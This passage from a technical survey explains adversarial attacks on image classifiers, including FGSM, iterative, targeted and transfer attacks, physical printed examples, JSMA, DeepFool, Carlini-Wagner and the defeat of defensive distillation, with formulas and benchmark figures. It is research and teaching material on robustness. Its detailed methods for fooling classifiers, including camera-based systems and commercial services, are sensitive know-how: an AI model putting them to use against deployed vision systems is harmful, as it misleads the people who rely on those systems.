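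Suppose a network gives an image the probabilities 0.70 for "husky", 0.29 for "malamute" and 0.01 for "airplane", and the husky label is correct. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the three class scores is each class's probability, minus 1 for the class named in the loss. For the untargeted attack, this gives:

(0.70 − 1, 0.29, 0.01) = (−0.30, 0.29, 0.01)

Raising the loss therefore means lowering the husky score and raising the malamute and airplane scores, with 29 times as much weight on malamute as on airplane. The malamute score is also closer to the husky score, at ln(0.70/0.29) ≈ 0.88 below it, while the airplane score is ln(0.70/0.01) ≈ 4.25 below.

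The least-likely-class method starts from a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.61, with the gradient (0.70, 0.29, −0.99). Moving against the gradient raises the airplane score and lowers both dog scores. The target has to stay fixed because, if the attacker chose it again at every step, "malamute" would become the least likely class as soon as "airplane" overtook it, and the next step would lower the airplane score.

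### Results on image files

Kurakin and colleagues tested attacks on Inception v3, an image classifier from Google, using all 50,000 ImageNet validation images and ε from 2 to 128. Even at the smallest ε, FGSM halved the network's top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which its first answer is correct. Increasing ε to 32 made almost no further difference. Above 32, accuracy fell slowly to nearly zero at ε = 128, where people could not recognise the images either.

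*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016), a follow-up on training networks to resist such attacks, gives exact top-1 accuracies for normally trained Inception v3 networks. The network in the FGSM row had less training than the one in the other two rows, so its accuracy on clean images is slightly lower.

| Attack | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
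|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 76.8% | 40.7% | 39.0% | 37.9% | 36.7% |
| Basic iterative | 78.3% | 31.4% | 28.1% | 26.4% | 25.9% |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |

The plateau is consistent with how FGSM works. Apart from clipping, its perturbation at ε = 32 is the same pattern as at ε = 2, but sixteen times stronger. If the pattern's direction is wrong for an image, a larger ε doesn't correct it. The least-likely-class method can make use of a larger ε because it updates its direction at each step.

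The basic iterative method also corrects its direction, yet it stalled at about 26%. This does not seem to be a general limit of untargeted attacks. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of attacks that transfer between networks, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran the same method for ten steps at ε = 16 against ResNet-50, another widely used classifier, which then misclassified 99.6% of the images.

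### Printing and photographing the attacks

All of these attacks assume that the attacker can give the network an exact file. A robot or surveillance system gets its images from a camera, which blurs and recolours them and can easily change a pixel value by more than the attack did. Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial examples would still work after passing through a camera.

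The researchers printed clean and altered images side by side on an office printer and photographed the sheets by hand with a Nexus 5X phone. They used codes printed in the corners to straighten and crop each picture automatically. They took the photographs in normal indoor light from roughly straight ahead, but deliberately did not control the exact lighting, angle or distance. They also did not adapt the attacks to the printer or camera, so an attacker who did could expect better results.

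Each combination of attack and ε used 102 images, selected in one of two ways. In the average case, the researchers picked images at random. In the prefiltered case, they picked images that the network classified correctly before the attack but misclassified afterwards with at least 80% confidence, with the correct class outside its top five answers. A real attacker with access to the model could select images the same way.

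To measure how many attacks the camera undid, they defined the destruction rate:

d = Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x_adv)) · C(T(x_adv)) / Σ C(x) · (1 − C(x_adv))

C is 1 if the network labels an image correctly and 0 otherwise, T is the transformation (here printing, photographing and cropping), and the sums run over all images. The denominator counts the images on which the attack worked before the transformation, and the numerator counts those that the network classified correctly again afterwards. If an attack fools the network on 80 images and the network classifies the photographs of 20 of them correctly, the destruction rate is 25%.

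These are the top-1 results at ε = 16. All columns except the last refer to the average case.

| Attack | Clean files | Altered files | Clean photos | Altered photos | Destruction rate | Destruction rate, prefiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 85.3% | 36.3% | 79.8% | 36.4% | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Basic iterative | 81.4% | 28.4% | 72.9% | 49.0% | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Least-likely-class | 79.4% | 1.0% | 71.1% | 60.0% | 72.2% | 87.5% |

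The network's accuracy under FGSM was practically the same on files and photographs. Photographing the images undid an eighth of the successful attacks but also caused new mistakes, as the lower accuracy on clean photographs shows. In this case the two effects happened to cancel out.

Accuracy under the least-likely-class method rose from 1.0% on the files to 60.0% on the photographs. Since the network recognised only 71.1% of the clean photographs, the attack lowered accuracy by about 11 percentage points, compared with 43 for FGSM. At ε = 4, the least-likely-class method reduced accuracy to 9.8% on files but lowered it by only one point on photographs (75.8% against 76.8%). With samples of only 102 images, a figure near 36% has a standard error of about five points, but the gap between destruction rates of 12.5% and 72.2% is far too large to be due to chance.

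The destruction rate measures only whether the label is wrong, so it does not show how many photographs the network still assigned to the least likely class. The method may have survived even less well as a targeted attack than these figures suggest.

Kurakin and colleagues explained the trade-off by the kind of perturbation each attack produces. FGSM adds a coarse pattern at full strength everywhere, while the iterative methods find finer patterns that depend on exact combinations of pixel values. Results on the prefiltered images support this explanation. With FGSM, the most confident mistakes survived better than randomly chosen images, as one would expect, but with both iterative methods they survived worse. This suggests that the iterative methods reach high confidence through delicate adjustments that a camera disturbs.

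FGSM, the method that needs the least computation, was therefore also the best for this kind of physical attack. With FGSM at ε = 16 and prefiltered images, the network labelled only 5.1% of the photographs correctly. But the correct class was among its top five answers for 39.4% of the photographs, so many of the mistakes may have been minor.

To see which part of the process undid the attacks, the researchers applied simpler transformations to 1,000 altered images. Changing the brightness or contrast undid fewer than 5% of the FGSM and basic iterative attacks and fewer than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid far more, up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks, but none of them undid every attack.

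"Adversarial examples in the physical world" also describes showing some of the printed images to a phone app that ran a different classifier, which mislabelled them too. The app stopped labelling a picture of a washing machine correctly once the perturbation was large enough. The paper gave no success rates for this demonstration, but the attack worked through a camera and on a model that had not been used to make the images. Later researchers made solid objects designed to fool a classifier from many angles.

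### Transfer to other networks

The same trade-off appears when the image file is unaltered but a different network classifies it. In their follow-up, Kurakin and colleagues made adversarial examples for one of four related Inception networks and tested them on the other three. Among examples that fooled the first network at ε = 16, between 47% and 59% of those made with FGSM also fooled another network, compared with 30–46% for the basic iterative method. The least-likely-class method fooled the first network more than 99% of the time, but only 9–15% of those examples also fooled another network.

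An attacker might instead alter every image without checking which attacks worked. In that case, the networks misclassified 45–55% of FGSM images and 27–35% of least-likely-class images. Inception v3 misclassifies about 22% of clean images, so the least-likely-class perturbations added few errors.

Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks overfit to the parameters of the network they are made for. They did not test this, but later work supports it, because techniques that make the search less specific to one network improve transfer. The best known is momentum, which replaces the current gradient with a running total:

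gₙ₊₁ = μgₙ + ∇ₓL / ‖∇ₓL‖₁

The attacker then steps by α · sign(gₙ₊₁). The factor μ sets how much the earlier gradients count, so a direction that appears only briefly has little influence. Wang and colleagues compared the three untargeted methods using examples made for ResNet-50. On VGG-16, a network of a different design, FGSM succeeded on 54.6% of images, the basic iterative method on 36.5%, and the same method with momentum on 57.9%. Taking ten steps instead of one therefore need not make an attack transfer worse, although it still does without momentum.

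### Getting the target class to transfer

These transfer rates count any wrong answer as a success. Making a second network give a particular wrong answer, such as "airplane", is harder. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) was the first large study of this, with 100 ImageNet photographs, five networks, and target classes chosen by hand to be far from the correct ones. The attacks used an optimiser with 100 steps and were allowed fairly large changes of about 23 grey levels (root mean square). Every attack produced its target class on the network it was made for, but only 0–4% did so on any other network.

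One-step attacks usually failed to produce the target label, even on the network used to compute them. Liu and colleagues examined a plane in the space of images, spanned by one network's gradient direction and a random direction, and found that each network assigned at most 21 of the 1,000 labels within it. A single step can only reach images along one line in such a plane, and the target class probably doesn't occur on that line.

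They also found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to each other. This is evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' suggestion that examples transfer because networks have similar gradients. However, the boundaries around the correct class lined up well in the slice, so a change that moved an image out of that region on one network often did so on another. The regions for other classes further out varied much more between networks, which helps explain why untargeted attacks transfer and targeted ones do not.

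To solve this, Liu and colleagues attacked four networks at once by raising the target label's average probability across them. A fifth network, not used in the attack, then gave the target label in 11–46% of cases, depending on the network, though the changes to the images were larger, at about 30 grey levels. The three highest rates were for ResNets, and in each of those tests two of the four attacked networks were also ResNets. The rates for VGG-16 and GoogLeNet were 24% and 11%. Liu and colleagues also submitted the images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model and list of labels they did not know. They judged that it returned a label close to the target for 18% of the images made with four networks and 2% of those made with VGG-16 alone.

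Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020) found in *On Success and Simplicity* that much of the difficulty of targeted transfer came from stopping too early. For several years, researchers had treated it as nearly impossible without training extra models for each target class. Most earlier studies had used 20 steps or fewer, which is enough for untargeted attacks, but targeted ones kept improving for hundreds. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the cross-entropy loss with the logit loss, which is the negative of the target's raw score. Both versions used momentum, random resizing of the image and smoothing of the gradient. When attacks were transferred from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, increasing the steps from 20 to 300 raised success from 26.9% to 42.6% with cross-entropy and from 29.3% to 72.5% with the logit loss.

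Zhao and colleagues attributed the difference to a vanishing gradient. In the husky example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the airplane score starts at −0.99 but shrinks to −0.01 once the airplane's probability reaches 0.99. The gradient of the logit loss stays at −1, so the attack keeps raising the airplane score. This may be only part of the reason. A method that uses only the gradient's signs takes steps of the same size however small the gradient becomes, unless it rounds to zero. The gradients of the two losses also point in different directions, because minimizing cross-entropy also involves lowering the other classes' scores.

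### How much the choice of target matters

The least likely class is a convenient stand-in for the hardest target. Finding the hardest target for certain requires running an attack toward every wrong class. ImageNet has 999 of these per image, so Carlini and Wagner tried only 100 random ones. Finding the least likely class takes a single pass through the network to rank the classes by probability.

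Zhao and colleagues tested how well this ranking predicts difficulty by moving the target down the list of 1,000 classes and measuring how often it transferred:

| Loss | 2nd | 10th | 200th | 500th | 800th | 1,000th (least likely) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 89.9% | 76.7% | 49.7% | 43.1% | 37.0% | 25.1% |
| Logit | 83.8% | 81.3% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 65.1% | 52.8% |

A targeted attack is harder when the model ranks the target class lower. The choice of target can also reverse a comparison between methods. Cross-entropy looks better than the logit loss when the target is the second most likely class, but the logit loss is twice as successful when the target is the least likely one. Researchers usually choose targets at random, but *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) reports that this made transfer results fluctuate considerably, since a cat is easier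 to turn into a dog than into an airplane. It recommends choosing targets by rank.

Some classes are hard to imitate from any starting point, so rank is not the only thing that matters. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) describes targeted attacks made with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. Against a ResNet trained to recognise 100 kinds of object, the attacks succeeded 95.3% of the time when the target was "bicycle" and 14.6% when it was "road". The paper suggests this is because networks recognise some classes by colours or broad shapes, which a small perturbation cannot easily reproduce.

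An attack aimed at a distant class on one network may cause only a minor mistake on another. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) collected 289,244 adversarial examples that had transferred between seven networks. The attacks had aimed at specific classes on the source network, but the study counted any wrong answer on the second network as a success. In 71% of cases, that answer was among the top five predictions for the clean image. Of the examples made from pictures of dogs and their relatives, 84.6% were misclassified as another class in the same group. That group contains 130 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so random mistakes would have stayed within it only about 13% of the time. Transfer studies that count every wrong label as a success therefore have the same sled-dog problem that led to the least-likely-class method.

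Targeted transfer has continued to improve. In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found that the target label transfers much better if the source network is trained to resist very small perturbations. This fits what Zhao and colleagues found when they removed the limit on the perturbation, which then began to resemble the target class. Different networks may share the features that people also recognise, even if they respond differently to faint ones.

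Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, traced many failed transfers to networks relying on different parts of the image to identify the target. An attack might plant the features of a marmoset in the lower left while another network relies on the lower right. Their method divides the image into 16 blocks, picks nine at random at each step, and aims each one separately at the target, along with the whole image. With ResNet-50 as the source and the logit loss, average success on four other networks rose from 38.6% to 49.7% for random targets and from 25.8% to 36.1% for the least likely class, which remained harder to reach.

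Zeng and colleagues also tested 100 images on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a list of labels. They counted an attack as successful if the target appeared anywhere in the list. Their method raised the logit attack's success rate from 6% to 11%. It also raised the success rate of a stronger attack, which mixes in features from other images, from 26% to 47%.

In the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the most successful targeted attack was L2T, which varies the image before computing each gradient. Using only ResNet-50, it made Swin, a vision transformer, output the target class for 84.3% of images. It had a success rate of 86.8% against a defence that tries to remove the perturbation before classification, but only 0.2% against an adversarially trained network. One other attack reached 45.2% on that network, and none of the rest exceeded 0.3%.

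## Attacks that seek the smallest change (2015–2017)

Smallest-change attacks look for the smallest change to an image that makes the model fail, whereas FGSM tests whether the model fails within a fixed budget ε. The L-BFGS attack of 2013 already did this, but slowly. Of the three better-known attacks that followed, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) changes only a few pixels, DeepFool steps to the nearest class boundary, and the Carlini–Wagner attack runs a long optimisation that usually finds the smallest perturbations of the three. The Carlini–Wagner attack also defeated defensive distillation, then one of the most promising defences.

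### JSMA: changing a few pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, designed JSMA to keep the number of changed pixels (ℓ0) low. FGSM uses the gradient of one number, the loss. JSMA uses the Jacobian, a table of how fast each class output changes with each input value. For a target class t, it gives pixel i this score:

S(i) = (∂Fₜ/∂xᵢ) · |Σⱼ≠ₜ ∂Fⱼ/∂xᵢ|

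The score is zero unless brightening the pixel raises the target's output Fₜ and lowers the sum of the other outputs.

Few single pixels meet both conditions, so the attack scores pairs. Suppose brightening one pixel changes the target's output at a rate of 5 and the other outputs at 0.1, while a second pixel has rates of −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one condition, but together their rates sum to 4.5 and −5.9, which gives a score of about 26.6. The attack sets the best pair to full brightness, recomputes the Jacobian and repeats until the label changes to the target or it has changed the maximum number of pixels allowed.

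With a cap of 14.5% of pixels, JSMA made the classifier output the attacker's chosen digit in 97.10% of 270,000 attempts on MNIST. The successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average, or 32 of 784. These changes can still be visible because each altered pixel turns fully white. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time. In a human test, people correctly identified 95.3% of unaltered digits, about 90% of those with less than 14.29% of their pixels changed, and 71% of those above that threshold.

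JSMA takes 16 rounds to change 32 pixels. Each round computes new derivatives and searches up to 307,000 pairs of pixels, whereas FGSM needs only one gradient in total. JSMA still took less than a second per digit. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of pixels, and Carlini and Wagner could not run JSMA on ImageNet, where each round would have involved about 2³⁶ operations.

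### DeepFool: stepping to the nearest boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a case that has an exact answer. A linear classifier with two classes computes f(x) = w·x + b and chooses the class by the sign of f(x). The boundary is the flat surface where f(x) = 0, and the shortest way there is straight along w:

distance = |f(x)| / ‖w‖₂, and r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

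In the toy classifier of the earlier sections, the "cat" score minus the "dog" score is f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂. At the image (0.5, 0.5), f(x) is 0.5 and ‖w‖₂ is √5, so the boundary is 0.224 away and r is (−0.2, 0.1). This matches the shortest perturbation found earlier by inspection. Adding r moves the image exactly onto the boundary, so DeepFool multiplies r by 1.02 to cross it.

For a deep network, DeepFool replaces f with its straight-line approximation at the current image, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats. For example, if a classifier has one input and f(x) = x² − 0.25, and the attack starts from x = 1, the nearest boundary is at 0.5. The slope at 1 is 2, so the first step goes to 1 − 0.75/2 = 0.625. The next two steps reach 0.5125 and 0.5002, and the 2% overshoot then moves x across the boundary. These steps are Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero.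 With many inputs, the steps can curve away from the shortest route, so DeepFool does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

With more than two classes, DeepFool computes the distance to each rival class and steps towards the nearest. The toy cat is 0.224 from "dog" and 0.5 from "ship", so DeepFool moves it towards "dog". The attack therefore cannot aim at a chosen class, as the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016), the manual of a widely used attack library, points out.

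DeepFool also works with other measures of the size of a change. For ℓ∞, the distance in the linear case becomes |f(x)| / ‖w‖₁, and each pixel moves up or down by that amount, depending on the sign of its weight. For the toy cat this gives 0.5/3 = 1/6, the ε at which FGSM began to succeed. On a linear two-class model, ℓ∞ DeepFool is FGSM with ε set, for each image, to the smallest value that reaches the decision boundary.

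Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared the average ℓ2 length of the perturbations, divided by the length of the image, and the time per image:

| Network | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (MNIST) | 0.20; 110 ms | 1.0; 20 ms | 0.25; over 4 s |
| Network in Network (CIFAR-10) | 0.023; 1,100 ms | 0.12; 180 ms | 0.024; over 50 s |
| GoogLeNet (ImageNet) | 0.0019; 800 ms | 0.047; 80 ms | not tested |

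DeepFool usually needed fewer than three steps. Across six networks it took four to ten times as long as FGSM, partly because each step needs a gradient for every class considered. Comparing perturbation sizes in ℓ2 puts FGSM at a disadvantage, because it is designed for ℓ∞ and had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. On the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, FGSM's perturbations were 3.5 to 5 times as large as DeepFool's in ℓ2, but two to three times as large in ℓ∞.

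An inaccurate estimate of the smallest change can also mislead researchers about how well a defence works. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network further on FGSM images and tracked its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. The FGSM estimates exaggerated the benefit and did not show an initial loss of robustness that the DeepFool estimates showed.

### The Carlini–Wagner attack

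Carlini and Wagner returned to the 2013 approach of minimising a distance plus a penalty, but tested which penalty works best. Their choice uses the logits, the class scores before softmax. Writing Zᵢ for the logit of class i and t for the target, the ℓ2 version of the attack is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

The inner difference is the margin by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the target's score. When κ (kappa) is 0, the penalty falls to zero as soon as the target's score matches that highest score, leaving only the distance to minimize. A larger κ requires the target to lead by κ, which produces a more confident mistake and a larger perturbation. Carlini and Wagner set κ to 0 for their main tests, and *DASH* (2025) describes this as still the usual choice.

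For the toy cat and the target "dog", the margin is 0.5 + 2δ₁ − δ₂. While the margin is positive, the best perturbation for a given c is (−c, c/2). At c = 0.1 the attack stops halfway, with "cat" still ahead by 0.25. At c = 0.2 it reaches the boundary at (−0.2, 0.1), and any larger c gives the same solution. Setting κ to 0.5 doubles the perturbation to (−0.4, 0.2).

In a deep network, a large c does cause harm, because the first steps then improve the margin without regard to the distance. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c with which the attack succeeds, by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. To keep pixel values between 0 and 1, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimise w. The perturbations are so small that rounding to whole grey levels can undo them. When that happens, the attack changes one pixel value at a time until it works again.

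Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties on MNIST. With random targets, the logit margin and cross-entropy both succeeded every time, but the margin gave a smaller average perturbation (3.47 versus 4.35). Three penalties based directly on probabilities failed on about half the images.

They attributed this to the need for one value of c to suit the whole search. Between an image and its adversarial example, the target's logit rises almost in a straight line, so the margin shrinks at a steady rate. The target's probability, however, barely moves at first and then climbs steeply. A penalty based on that probability needs an enormous c at the start, which is far too large near the boundary. This explains the three failures well but fits cross-entropy less well, because the logarithm keeps the gradient large at the start (−0.99 in the husky example).

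Cross-entropy also never reaches zero, so minimizing it still favors further change after the target class has the highest score. It also depends on the scores of all the classes instead of only the target's closest competitor. In the toy example, even with the best possible c, cross-entropy moves the cat to the boundary with a change of about (−0.17, 0.15). This is 3% longer than necessary because part of the change goes into keeping the score for "dog" above the score for "ship".

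The same penalty also works for the other two measures. The ℓ0 version starts with every pixel free to change, finds an ℓ2 solution, freezes the pixel that contributes least, and repeats until the attack fails. JSMA instead starts with an empty set and adds pixels. The ℓ∞ version penalises all changes above a threshold, which it gradually lowers. Researchers later adapted both JSMA and the Carlini–Wagner attack to point clouds.

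| Measure and target | Data | Carlini–Wagner | Best earlier attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, random target | MNIST | 16 | 45 (JSMA) |
| ℓ2, easiest target | MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 (DeepFool) |
| ℓ2, easiest target | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 (DeepFool) |
| ℓ2, untargeted | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 (DeepFool) |
| ℓ∞, random target | CIFAR-10 | 0.013 | 0.014 (basic iterative) |
| ℓ∞, least likely target | ImageNet | 0.01 | 0.03 (basic iterative) |

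The attack succeeded on every image. Its advantage over the other methods was large for ℓ0 and ℓ2 but small for ℓ∞. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the basic iterative method found smaller ℓ∞ perturbations (0.0078 against 0.0092). FGSM did as well as the others in untargeted attacks on ImageNet, where every method needed a perturbation of 0.004, or one grey level, but it reached a random target for only 2% of the images, however large ε was.

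This accuracy takes a lot of computation. In the comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c with 10,000 steps each, or 200,000 gradients per image, where FGSM needs one. Most of those steps were a safety margin, since 1,000 steps usually came within 5% of the best result. They reported that the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions were typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, but no image took more than a few minutes.

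### The defeat of defensive distillation

Defensive distillation changes how a network is trained, using a softmax with a "temperature" T:

pᵢ = e^(Zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(Zⱼ/T)

A high temperature makes the probabilities more even. The defender trains one network at a high temperature, such as T = 100, and records its probabilities for every training image. The defender then trains a second network of the same design, at the same temperature, to reproduce these probabilities. The second network runs at T = 1 when it classifies new images.

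In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that defensive distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network, and that it shrank the gradients used by the attack by a factor of 10³⁰. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that it also worked against FGSM.

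The tiny gradients made this evidence weak. A network trained at T = 100 learns logits about 100 times larger than usual, to make up for the division by T. Carlini and Wagner measured an average total logit size of 5.8 without distillation and 482 with it. When the temperature returns to 1, a gap between two logits that would normally be 5 is about 500, and the losing class gets a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰. This is too small for a 32-bit number, so it rounds to zero, as does the gradient. The attack then has no direction to follow, although adversarial examples are as close to the original images as before. Biggio and colleagues had encountered a similarly flat score in 2013.

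In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) scaled the logits back down and made two other small changes to an existing attack, which then produced the target class on 96.4% of MNIST images while changing 4.7% of the pixels. Carlini and Wagner's full attack, whose penalty bypasses softmax, succeeded on every image under all three measures. Distillation increased the ℓ2 change needed for a random target from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10, but even 0.60, spread over 3,072 values, is less than three grey levels per value. Raising T from 1 to 100 had almost no effect on the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but it sharply reduced JSMA's success rate.

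Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using its gradients. They made adversarial examples for an ordinary network, raising κ to make the mistakes more confident. At κ = 40, almost all of the examples transferred to the distilled network. They recommended this test for any new defence because it works even when a defence hides its gradients completely. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepted that attackers could evade the original method and proposed a revised version.

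### Smallest change or fixed budget?

A smallest-change attack gives one distance per image, and the attack's success rate at any ε can be calculated from these distances. Suppose model A fails on four images at distances of 1, 1, 9 and 9, and model B fails on all four at 4. At ε = 3, A gets two images right and B gets all four. At ε = 5, A still gets two right and B gets none. Which model looks more robust therefore depends on the ε tested. The average distance is higher for A (5, against 4 for B) and doesn't show B's lead at ε = 3. Plotting accuracy against ε shows where the order changes.

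Smallest-change figures are therefore most informative when no particular ε matters, or when the models being compared would all score near 0% or 100% at the usual ε. A fixed budget is the better test if the attacker faces a known limit, and it takes much less computation. It also suits transfer attacks, which benefit from using the whole budget. With either method, a weak attack makes the model look more robust than it is. For example, a search for the smallest change overestimates the distance if it stops early.

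In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared how small a perturbation different attacks find. They ran 102 implementations of gradient attacks with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, and turned fixed-budget attacks into smallest-change ones by searching over ε. For each image, they kept the smallest perturbation that any attack had found. An attack scores 100% if it matches that smallest size on every image.

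On CIFAR-10, σ-zero, a later sparse attack, scored highest for ℓ0 (98.4%), and DDN, which adjusts a perturbation's length separately from its direction, scored highest for ℓ2 (92.9%). DeepFool scored 40.6% for ℓ2 in one software library and 32.3% in another, though in the first it used only a fraction of the 2,000 permitted passes. FGSM scored 62.9% for ℓ∞ and the Carlini–Wagner attack 62.5%. The limit on passes puts the Carlini–Wagner attack at a large disadvantage because it normally uses many more. The ℓ1 version of APGD, an automated form of PGD, scored 90.9% in its original code but 25.6% in a library that restarted it five times by default and so used up the passes.

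In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) combined several smallest-change attacks and divided 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 passes among them. The attacks they chose from did not include DeepFool or the Carlini–Wagner attack. They compared the combinations with AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, on 13 defended models that they had not used to make their choice. Over the whole range of ε, the largest combination came at least as close as AutoAttack to the best known results on 12 models for ℓ2 and 10 for ℓ∞. At the single ε that leaderboards use for ℓ∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5.

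When Scionis and colleagues varied ε for ℓ2, 17 of 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. They proposed ranking defences by the area under the whole accuracy curve, divided by the area that the best defence for each image would give. The ranking still depends on how the size of the change is measured, and the model that came first for ℓ∞ was 16th for ℓ2. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so the method can overrate a defence that hides its gradients, as defensive distillation did.

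## Adversarial training and the search for a reliable test (2016–2026)

Researchers use attacks both to produce training examples for a network and to measure how often the trained network fails. If they use the same weak attack for both, the network can score well by making that attack fail while others still work. Researchers made this mistake several times with one-step attacks such as FGSM. Since 2020 they have mostly used AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning, to compare defences.

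### Label leaking

Goodfellow and colleagues had trained a network on FGSM images of handwritten digits in 2014. In their follow-up on training at scale, Kurakin and colleagues tried one-step attacks on ImageNet, using Inception v3 and 50 machines. In each batch of 32 images they replaced 16 with adversarial versions made against the current network, and they weighted the loss like this:

(Σ L(clean images) + 0.3 · Σ L(adversarial images)) / (16 + 0.3 · 16)

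They drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each image, because networks trained with a single ε resisted only that ε.

The network trained on FGSM images correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images altered by FGSM with ε = 8. Kurakin and colleagues called this higher accuracy under attack label leaking. The FGSM formula contains the correct label y, so the perturbation carries information about y. In logistic regression, for example, FGSM adds −ε·sign(w) to every image labelled +1 and +ε·sign(w) to every image labelled −1, so the perturbation alone reveals the label. In a deep network the pattern varies between images, but Kurakin and colleagues believed it was still simple enough for the network to learn.

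Their remedy was to take a single step towards the least likely class:

x_adv = x − ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y_LL))

The target y_LL comes from the network's own output, so the attacker never uses the correct label. The table gives top-1 accuracy for two networks, each trained and tested with the same attack.

| Attack used for training and testing | Clean images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
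| FGSM | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| One-step least-likely-class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The 2014 digit classifier had also leaked labels, but on at most 79 of 10,000 test images, too few for anyone to notice.

In the main experiments, which used a higher learning rate, training on one-step least-likely-class examples lowered accuracy on clean images by less than one percentage point, to 77.6%. The network's accuracy on images attacked the same way at ε = 8 was 74.5%, compared with 27.2% for an ordinary network. But the iterative least-likely-class method still cut the accuracy of a network trained this way to 3.0% at ε = 8, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary one. Against the basic iterative method, accuracy was slightly lower with adversarial training (23.5%) than without it (26.4%). Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, but it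 didn't help. They suspected that it would only work with much larger networks.

They were somewhat reassured because one-step examples, which their network resisted, transfer between networks better than iterative ones. An attacker without access to the network would therefore seem to have few effective attacks.

### Masked gradients

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) tested that reasoning on the same trained network and found it wrong. With ε = 16, the one-step attack produced an error rate of 26.6% when computed on the network itself and 36.3% when computed on an undefended Inception v4 and then transferred. The attacker who knew less about the network did better, which should not happen if the network's own gradients are useful for computing the attack.

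Their explanation is that a network can reach a low loss on one-step examples without becoming robust. Training can make the loss surface curve sharply around each image, so that the gradient there is a poor guide for the attack. The attack then produces harmless perturbations, and the training loss falls. This effect, known as gradient masking, also explains the similar result that Goodfellow and colleagues found on handwritten digits in 2014.

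To get away from the bent region, Tramèr and colleagues spent half the budget on a random step before computing the gradient:

x′ = x + (ε/2) · sign(random noise)

x_adv = x′ − (ε/2) · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x′, y_LL))

This still needs only one gradient, yet it raised the error rate from 26.6% to 64.8%. Two ordinary gradient steps raised it to 58.3%, so a random first step from the starting image was more effective than a gradient step. The gradient's average length was greater than in an ordinary network (0.17 against 0.10), whereas under defensive distillation the gradient had vanished. However, the perturbations from one-step and multi-step attacks had become almost unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.02 instead of 0.13.

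Tramèr and colleagues proposed taking some of the adversarial training examples from other, fixed networks, because the network being trained cannot distort their gradients. For a larger network, Inception ResNet v2, this reduced the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 34.5% to 27.0%, with an error rate of 20.2% on clean images. The network came first of 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences, but it did not withstand iterative attacks by someone with full access to it. The competition's eventual winner averaged 95.3% accuracy over all submitted attacks but only 11.8% on some of them.

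### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as one problem with two parts:

min over θ of E[ max over δ ∈ S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all those that change no pixel value by more than ε, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. If training brings the whole expression close to zero, the loss on typical data stays low under every permitted perturbation. FGSM finds the inner maximum only where the loss is nearly linear across S, which explains why training on FGSM examples can work for a small ε and fail for a large one.

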